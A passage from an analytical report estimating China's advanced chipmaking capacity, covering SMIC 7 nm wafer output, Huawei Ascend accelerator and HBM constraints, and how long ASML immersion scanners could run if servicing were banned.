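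| Accelerator | Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators from 3.2 million wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 20% | 16 | 8 | 26 million |
| Ascend 910C | 40% | 32 | 16 | 52 million |
| Ascend 950 | 38% | 54 | 27 | 88 million |
| Ascend 950 | 58% | 82 | 41 | 130 million |

The figures for the 950 are probably too high. Epoch AI writes that SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3, which is newer than the 910C's process and harder to run. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield fewer than ten 950s.

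Even so, Huawei's plans need very little of this capacity. Its reported goal for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, that takes 100,000 wafers a year, which three to six scanners could expose. The American Enterprise Institute's claim that China's fleet can "almost certainly" print 1.6 million dies is therefore well supported, but such a small target gives little indication of the fleet's maximum output.

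### How much 7 nm capacity is there?

Estimates of real capacity are far below 270,000 wafers a month, and they differ. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. Five months later, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported that the whole country produced fewer than 20,000. Two people told the newspaper that China wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and one of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

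We can work backwards to estimate how many immersion scanners each level would occupy. The low estimate assumes 40 passes per wafer and 1.44 million passes per machine, and the high estimate assumes 60 passes per wafer and 1 million per machine.

| Wafers per month | Basis | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nikkei Asia, upper limit for early 2026 | 7–14 |
| 45,000 | Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | 15–32 |
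| 60,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2026 | 20–43 |
| 100,000 | target for 2027 or 2028 | 33–72 |
| 600,000 | target for 2030 | 200–430 |

The figures differ partly because Patel and colleagues estimate installed capacity at the end of a year, while Nikkei Asia reports output. Output trails capacity while a company is expanding, because a fab has to qualify new machines before it can run products on them, and a wafer then takes months to finish. SMIC is expanding, and Nikkei Asia reports that its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, has led an effort to copy the Shanghai 7 nm process at its Beijing plants. Idle machines are a less likely explanation, since James reported that SMIC's fabs as a whole were running at nearly full capacity in mid-2026.

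Huawei's sales offer a rough check. It has sold 100 million Kirin products since 2023, or about 32 million a year. At 320 working phone chips per wafer, those would need about 8,000 wafers a month. The 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would need another 8,000 or so, at the lower yields in the table above. The total of about 16,000 is closer to Nikkei Asia's figure than to SemiAnalysis's. But it leaves out SMIC's other customers, and Huawei would need more wafers if N+3 has more defects than assumed here.

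Fabs outside SMIC may also supply AI chips. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Huawei denied having plans for its own fabs, but Patel and colleagues believe it owns and runs them, and they estimate that its network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. If these fabs have started volume production of advanced chips, the national total should exceed SMIC's, which would make Nikkei Asia's low figure harder to reconcile with the others.

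### Why the ceiling is so much higher

The calculation assumes that all 90 machines from 2024 make 7 nm logic, but most probably went to memory makers and fabs for older chips. Moving ten of them to a 7 nm line would add little output without more deposition, etch and measurement machines, and US rules limit SMIC's purchases of the best American ones for its advanced lines.

Low yield reduces the number of working chips a fab gets from its wafers, but not the number of wafers it can start. Fabs also use scanner time on test, reworked and scrapped wafers, especially with a new process such as N+3.

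An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that rapid expansion remains difficult with so many equipment restrictions. Scanners themselves could become the limit at the 2030 target of 600,000 wafers a month. Producing that many would take more than half of China's roughly 350 immersion scanners on generous assumptions, and more than all of them on cautious ones.

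### Huawei's output and the dies from TSMC

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to a million accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimated 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs in 2025. Bloomberg's sources gave lower figures. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, citing the same Bloomberg report, says the whole Ascend line would use up to a million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026.

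SemiAnalysis's 805,000 accelerators would need about 1.46 million dies, because most of them were two-die 910Cs. That is well above the million in Bloomberg's report, so the two accounts differ even when both are counted in dies. Bloomberg's figures also include dies that Huawei already had in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, so the 1.6 million does not measure what Chinese scanners would print in 2026.

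Much of that stock came from Taiwan. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei used the Chinese company Sophgo as a front to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. TechInsights took apart the 910C and found TSMC logic dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the House Select Committee on China (2025).

The dies Huawei received from TSMC could have supplied nearly all the Ascend chips it sold in 2024 and 2025. The Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for those years contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 2.5 million, still fewer than it had received from TSMC. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, but the American Enterprise Institute says that most of the accelerators shipped in 2025 used TSMC dies. Output in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of how many chips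 multipatterning on scanners in China can supply. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026, which makes 2026 the first real test of that supply.

US officials have sharply raised their estimates of Huawei's output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark". By December, officials thought Huawei could make millions of 910C-family accelerators in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. That estimate was one reason the US let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China.

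Nvidia had lobbied for the decision. In a report to the government, obtained by The Wire China, it put Huawei's sales at 200,000 to 450,000 accelerators in 2024 and a million in 2025, and said SMIC's production of the 910C would reach 50,000 a month by the end of 2026. Nvidia did no new modelling and took its numbers from think tanks, banks and SemiAnalysis. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who opposed the decision, doubted whether China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all".

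Neither position has held up well. SMIC's dies were going into a new Ascend chip in volume by early 2026. But each 910C also needs eight stacks of memory, so 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks. Chinese companies had imported only 13 million in total and had already used many of them.

### Memory, packaging or logic?

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies on a densely wired base, called an interposer, and can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates and 11.4 million in all.

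In September 2025 they argued that memory had replaced logic as the main limit on Huawei's chip production. They expected SMIC to need only a small share of its advanced capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies. They expected CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory. In trade talks, China asked the US to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography, which supported their view.

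Huawei avoided part of the shortage by redesigning the product. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in volume. Its memory transfers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies but uses HBM. The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. Prefill requires many calculations for each byte of data, so slow memory reduces speed less than it does when the model generates its answer.

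Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on the memory available for each product. The last column gives the units as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022. These figures are derived from Epoch AI's total of 880,000 and its rating of the 950 at about half an H100.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
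| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025. If Epoch AI is right, the number nearly doubled, but half of them are a product that doesn't need HBM. More than 40 percent of the computing power still depends on foreign memory. The smuggling figures are weak because Epoch AI infers them from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It calls the result highly speculative, and Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed by 2025.

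News from the second half of 2026 suggests that HBM is still scarce:

- By September, Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000.
- In late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, as Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported. Huawei sells accelerators with HBM under its own name but doesn't disclose who makes it. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.
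- In December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next accelerator, the 960DT, to bring their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*.

Other observers emphasize limits on logic chip production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a DIGITIMES commentary (Liang and Li, 2026), calls SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. That leaves open how it compares with memory. Nikkei Asia describes advanced capacity as a key bottleneck. Officials help decide how much each company gets, and Huawei gets priority, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

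Suppose China produces 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the lower capacity figure, and uses half of them for the Ascend 950. At 27 accelerators per wafer, those wafers would supply 3.2 million a year, ten times the 320,000 for which Epoch AI estimates there is enough HBM. Logic would become scarcer than HBM only if N+3 had more than about 0.8 fatal defects per square centimetre. The comparison changes if the 950PR is included, because it doesn't compete for HBM. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same wafers would supply about 1.2 million accelerators, only slightly more than the 1.07 million 950s of both kinds in Epoch AI's estimate.

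HBM supply therefore sets how many of its better accelerators Huawei can make. The supply of logic dies could already limit the 950PR if N+3 yields are poor, and it probably does limit the smaller chip designers that wait behind Huawei for manufacturing capacity.

Packaging seems to be less of a problem because China has large, experienced assembly companies such as JCET and Tongfu, though the American Enterprise Institute lists it with logic and memory as one of three bottlenecks. Epoch AI assumes that 20 percent of packages fail, wasting the dies and memory in them. Its estimates also assume that memory is always the limit, so Huawei would make fewer accelerators than projected if packaging or logic turned out to be tighter.

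### Total computing power compared with Nvidia's

Counting accelerators overstates Huawei's position because each one has less computing power than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI, by the 1,979 trillion operations per second of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in a 16-bit format. On this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia is expected to make equal 23 million. Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number but less than 4 percent by computing power, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

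Other analysts reach similar results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 910Cs made in 2025 would have had 5.3 percent of the total processing power of the chips Nvidia produced that year, according to The Wire China. The independent researcher Lennart Heim estimated that the US would produce the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs over 2025 and 2026.

Epoch AI's forecast to 2028 asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It rests on these main assumptions:

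- CXMT devotes 30,000 wafer starts a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The figures come from SemiAnalysis.
- Finished accelerators follow five months after the wafers start.
- Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028. It also gets all the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output.
- Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in the next two years.

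Under these assumptions, Huawei's output grows to about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Two factors multiply to give the gap:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory supply catches up considerably in this forecast, but Nvidia's faster chips cancel much of the gain. The exact ratios depend on uncertain inputs. The forecast assumes that CXMT reaches each figure only at the end of the year and that accelerators follow five months later, which together cut Huawei's 2026 output to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its 2028 accelerator will have, and reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Huawei's 2028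 output is 3.2 percent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, a higher share than when measured by calculations.

The forecast also leaves out accelerators without HBM, which make up the largest part of Huawei's output in 2026. Adding the 950PR raises the output based on Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI saw no sign of more such products in Huawei's roadmap, but Huawei has since announced the 960DT, a training version, for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). If the 960PR also uses slower memory, Huawei could stay above the forecast. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand.

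More memory alone wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis thought 5 million 910Cs were possible in 2026 with unlimited HBM, which would equal about 4 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. In theory, the 90 scanners could supply at most 88 million Ascend 950s, equal to about 44 million H100s, which is more than Nvidia's output. But at four HBM stacks each, those chips would need 350 million stacks, about 175 times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make that year.

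The chips on Huawei's roadmap won't provide much more computing power per wafer. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects its N+4 process to raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement has to come from more silicon in each package. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, each 970 needs 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950, and a wafer supplies correspondingly fewer accelerators. LogicFolding has the same drawback, because every added layer comes from another wafer.

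Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. With N+4's density and the lower yield assumed for the 950, the logic dies would take roughly 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month and 20 to 65 immersion scanners. The DRAM would take far more scanners. If each DRAM wafer needed just ten immersion passes, a figure chosen only for illustration, 2 million wafers a month would occupy 170 to 240 scanners.

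## How long can the machines run without their maker?

The output estimates above assume that China's scanners stay in working order. ASML still services them, but the Senate version of the MATCH Act would end that service. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, breaks down the estimate of 343 imported immersion scanners by model. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 22 are NXT:2050i, 6 are NXT:2100i, and about 45 are NXT:1970i or older. The estimate counts imports, so it may include machines that no longer run.

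### What keeps a scanner within its specification

A scanner gets worse even when nothing breaks. Its parts wear, age and shift by tiny amounts, and at a 32.5 nm pitch a constant shift of one nanometre makes incomplete cuts about a hundred times as common. Engineers therefore recalibrate the machine regularly and replace some modules on a schedule. The main effects follow from what each part does:

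| Part | What changes with use | What the fab notices |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | electrodes erode and optics age | unstable dose, slower exposure, eventually no light |
| Projection lens | ultraviolet light slowly alters the glass, and deposits build up | distorted images, worse matching between scanners |
| Wafer stage | calibration drifts, and moving cables and hoses wear | worse overlay |
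| Wafer table | the surface that holds the wafer wears down | local errors in focus and overlay |
| Water hood | surfaces wear or get dirty | bubbles, stray droplets and more defects |
| Software | nothing wears, but settings no longer suit a changed process | errors that the machine could have corrected |

Of the scanner's parts, the light source wears most predictably. It makes light by sending electric pulses through a gas that contains fluorine, and each pulse slightly erodes the electrodes. Its life therefore depends on how many exposures the scanner makes, and multipatterning adds exposures to every wafer.

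虎嗅网 reports that parts of the light source, lens and wafer stage have fixed replacement cycles, but doesn't say how long they are. Chinese fabs handle some daily maintenance themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults, and repair or replace parts.

The usually quoted interval for scheduled service is six months. The American Enterprise Institute uses this figure and cites *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. The commentary attributes the figure to one unnamed expert. Lithos Graphien, the pseudonymous lithography veteran, wrote in 2024 that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. The two accounts are compatible, because a scanner can keep running after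 its scheduled service is due.

Much of the work between scheduled visits is fault-finding. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a 24-hour support team for EUV machines in Arizona. Each shift gives the next a report on the problems of the past 12 hours, and second-line engineers help first-line engineers prioritise them. Immersion scanners are more mature and probably need less attention, but a fab without ASML would have to build a similar organisation.

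A Chinese fab cut off from ASML would also lose ASML's repair system, so it would have to find someone to repair its broken modules as well as someone to sell it new ones. ASML reconditions machines and parts at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, according to Powers (2023). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a reuse rate of 90 percent for parts returned by customers and its own factory, but that rate doesn't measure what share of replacement parts are repaired ones.

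### What ASML may still do in China

ASML can maintain the scanners it has sold to China, within limits that depend on the model and the owner. In 2024, Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told Reuters that under US restrictions ASML could service a limited number of systems only without US content, but could install and service everything else it had sold (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). The restricted systems are probably those in the advanced fabs that US rules single out.

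In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for any machine that has come under export control, even if ASML sold it before the controls applied (Taipei Times, 2024). These machines include the 1970i and 1980i. The ministry indicated that it was not planning additional limits on servicing.

| Machine and owner | Maintenance by ASML | Parts and software |
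|---|---|---|
| Immersion models older than the 1970i, ordinary fabs | allowed | no Dutch licence needed |
| 1970i and 1980i, ordinary fabs | allowed | Dutch licence needed |
| 2000i and later, ordinary fabs | allowed | Dutch licence needed |
| Scanners in advanced fabs under US rules | allowed, but US rules restrict American staff | no US content; Dutch licence needed for controlled models |

The limits on performance upgrades described earlier also apply, according to Tom's Hardware.

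The US government has wanted stricter rules since at least April 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that it was pressing the Netherlands to stop the servicing. That August, Bloomberg's sources expected the Dutch to let the licences for ASML's spare parts expire at the end of the year, according to Lithos Graphien. But CNAS described servicing as still active in December 2025. At that time the US Bureau of Industry and Security was preparing rules against even the permitted servicing, Fudzilla reported, but a trade truce with China had left the rules' future unclear.

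The existing limits are a partial test of a ban. If Wennink's limited group includes SMIC's 7 nm lines, those lines have had no US parts through ASML since at least early 2024. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California, so the restriction should affect one of the parts that wear out fastest. Yet SMIC has since introduced N+3 and expanded production. It may have used stockpiled parts, taken some from its other fabs, or bought lasers from Gigaphoton. A full ban would be much harder to absorb because SMIC would also lose ASML's non-American engineers and parts.

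### How the fleet would decline after a ban

There is no good public estimate of how long the machines would last. CNAS says that a cut-off would significantly degrade the fleet "in just a year", but gives no calculation. The figure may be based on two of the six-month intervals its expert mentioned. Lithos Graphien expected in 2024 that scanners cut off from spare parts at the end of that year would work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", and that each would eventually become useless. ASML's failure records could settle the question, but the company doesn't publish them.

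The order of failures is easier to predict than their dates. ASML's remote diagnosis and software updates would stop at once, though the scanners would keep printing. Faults would take longer to find, so each machine would spend more time idle. Over the following months, overlay and focus would drift wherever the fab's engineers couldn't carry out ASML's calibrations. Machines would stop as the fab ran out of spare light sources and other parts that wear out. The projection lens would probably last longest, but it is the hardest part to replace.

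Worsening overlay would affect advanced chips before older ones. If a 1980Di's single-machine overlay doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 nm, on-product overlay would rise from 2.2 to 3.5 nm, given process errors typical of the 5 nm node. In the earlier model of a cut at a 32.5 nm pitch, this would reduce the room for constant errors from 2.3 to 0.9 nm. For a 28 nm process, nearly 13 nm would remain. A fab could therefore use its worst scanners to make older chips and keep its best ones for 7 nm.

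Cannibalising broken machines could slow the decline considerably. If a scanner has five critical modules, each of which fails at random after ten years on average and cannot be repaired, then a module fails in each machine every two years on average. If a single failure retires the scanner, half the fleet is gone after 1.4 years. But a retired scanner still contains four working modules. If engineers can move these freely into other machines, the fleet shrinks only as fast as the supply of each module, and it takes 6.9 years to halve. With n such modules, ideal cannibalisation slows the decline by a factor of n.

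| Average module life | Parts taken from broken scanners? | Running after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | no | 37% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 years | yes | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 10 years | no | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 years | yes | 90% | 74% | 61% |

These module lives are assumptions, and the table is not a forecast. It leaves out stockpiled parts and repairs, which would help the fleet last longer. It also assumes, optimistically, that a module fits any other scanner and works there after calibration. China has about 270 NXT:1980i scanners but only six NXT:2100i, so the best machines have the fewest others to take parts from. Random failure is also a poor description of light sources, because they wear with use. Those in busy scanners of a similar age would wear out at about the same time, so a broken scanner's light source would have little life left for use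 in another machine.

Even a much smaller fleet could supply a lot of advanced logic. By the earlier estimate, making 60,000 advanced wafers a month takes 20 to 43 immersion scanners, and China has imported about 300 that are 1980i or better models. If the government gave advanced logic priority, scanners wouldn't limit that level of production until only about 14 percent of the fleet, or 43 machines, was still running. In the model, the fleet shrinks to that size in two to four years without donor parts and in 10 to 19 years with them.

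Taking scanners from memory makers would worsen the memory shortage, so a ban could reduce Huawei's output by shrinking its memory supply before it affected logic production. Moving a scanner to another fab also requires reinstalling and recalibrating it, which ASML's engineers normally do.

### Who could take over the work?

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event held by the news site Semafor in November that if ASML left, someone would immediately service the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs using their machines kept running without the maker's service. The account comes from 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*.

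Fouquet didn't name the peers in that account. He may have meant the American makers of etch and deposition machines, because US rules have restricted Americans' support for certain Chinese fabs since October 2022. If so, the precedent is weaker for scanners. Chinese companies make competing etch and deposition machines, which supplied more than 40 percent of the domestic market in 2025. For lithography the share was 18 percent, mostly in simpler machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Far fewer engineers in China would know how to repair an immersion scanner than an etch or deposition machine.

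Some independent engineers evidently know how to do part of this work. The same article says fabs have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to prepare for a service ban. If the Financial Times's account of the 2025 upgrades is right, independent engineers have replaced wafer stages and sensors at Chinese fabs. Engineers who can install and calibrate a better stage can probably also replace a worn one with the same model.

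Spare parts would also be hard to control. Lithos Graphien writes that most of them fit both restricted and unrestricted scanners, so enforcement depends on knowing where each part goes. A commenter on that article linked to a Dutch news report and said Russia was still getting parts for its old ASML machines, apparently mostly through China. Small, common parts would be easier to divert than a lens or a complete wafer stage.

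### The scanner that Chinese technicians reportedly broke

Brandon Weichert's unverified story of a dismantled ASML scanner suggests that Chinese engineers are less capable than this. Weichert wrote on X on 19 October 2025 that the scanner's owners had reported a breakdown, and that ASML's technicians found the owners had caused it by taking the machine apart. He said they had wanted to learn how to build newer models. He didn't know whether ASML had repaired the machine, and he thought the company was unlikely to honour its service agreement.

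The Asia Times report on the post names neither the Chinese firm nor the model. TrendForce later attributed the account of the damage to unnamed "sources". This makes the story look better supported than it is, because nothing shows that they are independent of Weichert.

The failure is technically believable. A columnist quoted by Asia Times says that dismantling a scanner can let in particles and cause drift in its interferometers, which measure position with light. That description fits ASML's older XT machines better than the NXT models, which use grid plates to measure stage position. Even if the story is true, it is little evidence of how well other teams could maintain intact scanners.

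### The case for ending service, and the case against

The American Enterprise Institute argues that without limits on servicing, China's fleet "could remain operational indefinitely" and so undermine every other control on lithography. It wants the limits to depend on what a machine can do rather than who owns it, so that fabs not on any restricted list would lose service too. The warning is sound. CNAS says that ASML's servicing could extend the machines' lives to 30 years, and Lithos Graphien notes that the company still supports scanners it made three decades ago. Banning only new sales would therefore leave China's present capacity in place for longer than any current chip process is likely to matter.

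The fleet would not necessarily stop soon after ASML left. CNAS writes that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, but independent engineers reportedly work on the machines too. CNAS argues more convincingly that China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers, and that those who keep old ASML machines running have less time to develop new Chinese ones.

@lithos_graphein starts from the same work but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a ban would give the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna about 350 scanners that it would be "free to service and reverse engineer part by part". The article considers the data the scanners generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs, even more valuable. With that data, it argues, a Chinese company could build the restricted machines itself and make the export controls irrelevant.

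A ban would free fewer than 350 scanners for study, because the fabs need most of them to make chips. The scanners are already in China, and their owners could take three apart today and lose less than 1 percent of the fleet. But they would risk losing ASML's support for those machines and perhaps for others. A ban would remove that deterrent, and the owners would lose little by dismantling broken scanners that they had no spare parts to repair.

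Chinese engineers would gain more from practice servicing the scanners than from access to them. Dismantling a single scanner teaches a team how it fits together but very little about how it ages. If each of 343 scanners needs service twice a year, Chinese engineers would take over nearly 700 services annually, and they would see how the same part fails in many machines and which repairs last.

The claim about data is plausible but harder to assess. Records from hundreds of working scanners would show which errors matter in production, which a new manufacturer can't learn from a few test machines. To use the records, a Chinese company would have to get past whatever protects them, interpret ASML's formats and link each signal to a physical cause. Another reader of Lithos Graphien's article doubted that software locks would hold for long. If that is right, Chinese engineers could break the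 locks while ASML's staff are still there, although the staff might notice. A ban would give the engineers more time and less to lose, but it wouldn't supply the lenses or precision manufacturing that a new scanner needs.

ASML makes a similar case. It wants to keep control of its machines partly to keep sensitive information from leaking to Chinese maintenance companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. Fouquet has said that once China learns to maintain the machines alone, it will keep that ability even if the policy later changes, 虎嗅网 reports. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

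ASML also has a lot of money at stake. It earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on immersion sales and servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 percent, according to 虎嗅网. Fouquet therefore has good reason to play down what a ban would achieve, though he may still be right about independent engineers.

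Both sides say little about enforcement, where ASML's presence helps the governments that want tighter controls. Lithos Graphien writes that no Chinese company can run these scanners in secret, because ASML accounts for all of them and monitors them from its factory. Service visits could also reveal that a fab has moved a machine or fitted it with parts from another source. After a full ban, the US and Dutch governments would need other ways to learn where the scanners are and what condition they are in.

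Much of the disagreement is about time. @lithos_graphein thinks the chips China makes with its present scanners will become obsolete and that the United States has time to wait. Supporters of a ban worry about the AI processors China could make in the next few years, but stockpiled and salvaged parts would help most during those years. In the model above, between 55 and 74 percent of the scanners still run after three years if engineers can reuse parts from broken ones. Without those parts, only 5 to 22 percent do. A ban would therefore reduce output quickly only if Chinese engineers were poor at salvage and repair. In that case, they would also learn less from the machines than @lithos_graphein fears.

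## Can Chinese-made machines enlarge or replace the imported fleet?

If Chinese toolmakers succeed, the imported scanners only have to last until domestic ones are ready. Otherwise, China has a fixed stock of machines that slowly wears out. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that China would need time to develop its own lithography, but that the stockpile of ASML machines had "clearly bought them time".

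Chinese-made scanners could enlarge the imported fleet before they can replace it. If a Chinese scanner is good enough for 28 nm chips, a fab could use it for that work and free an ASML scanner for 7 nm chips. To replace the imported fleet, Chinese scanners would have to print the critical layers of 7 nm chips at a reasonable speed and yield.

### SMEE, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on DUV machines since 2002, when the government made it lead contractor for a dry 193 nm machine. That effort fell well short, according to the AI Futures Project. SMEE has had sustained sales only of simpler machines that use 365 nm light, and CSIS puts its share of the world market for those at just 4 percent. It sold about $50 million worth of a 248 nm machine in the early 2010s, then discontinued it for lack of interest. Its 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips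 has had negligible sales. One executive told Nikkei Asia that a chipmaker's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the fab.

Yuliangsheng, also in Shanghai, is younger than SMEE and has closer ties to Huawei. It appears to have been founded in 2022 and is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng are developing an immersion scanner together, with technical help and staff from SMEE. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, according to The Next Web.

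Shanghai Aishengna is a state-owned company that was almost unknown before July 2026. It was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

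### From a test machine to series production

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. According to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), the machine suits 28 nm chips, and SMIC aimed to reach 7 nm with multipatterning. The newspaper's sources thought 5 nm was also possible, at lower yields. They called the early results promising, but a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of adjustment before it is stable enough for production. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*, the scanner had probably only just printed its first test patterns.

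*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, published by The Information on 27 July 2026, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The company expected to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Two days later, Reuters identified the company as Aishengna. Reuters' source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

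In September 2026 the Financial Times gave a different account, in which Yuliangsheng was to produce 12 machines by the end of the year and Huawei was coordinating the effort. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) points out the conflict:

| | Reports of July 2026 | Financial Times, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the machines | Aishengna, with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | Yuliangsheng, with support from SMEE |
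| Who leads the effort | Aishengna | Huawei |
| Machines in 2026 | about 5 | 12 |
| Machines in 2027 | about 20 | not given |

The July reports also disagree with each other about deliveries. Reuters reported that chipmakers would receive the machines during 2026, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five.

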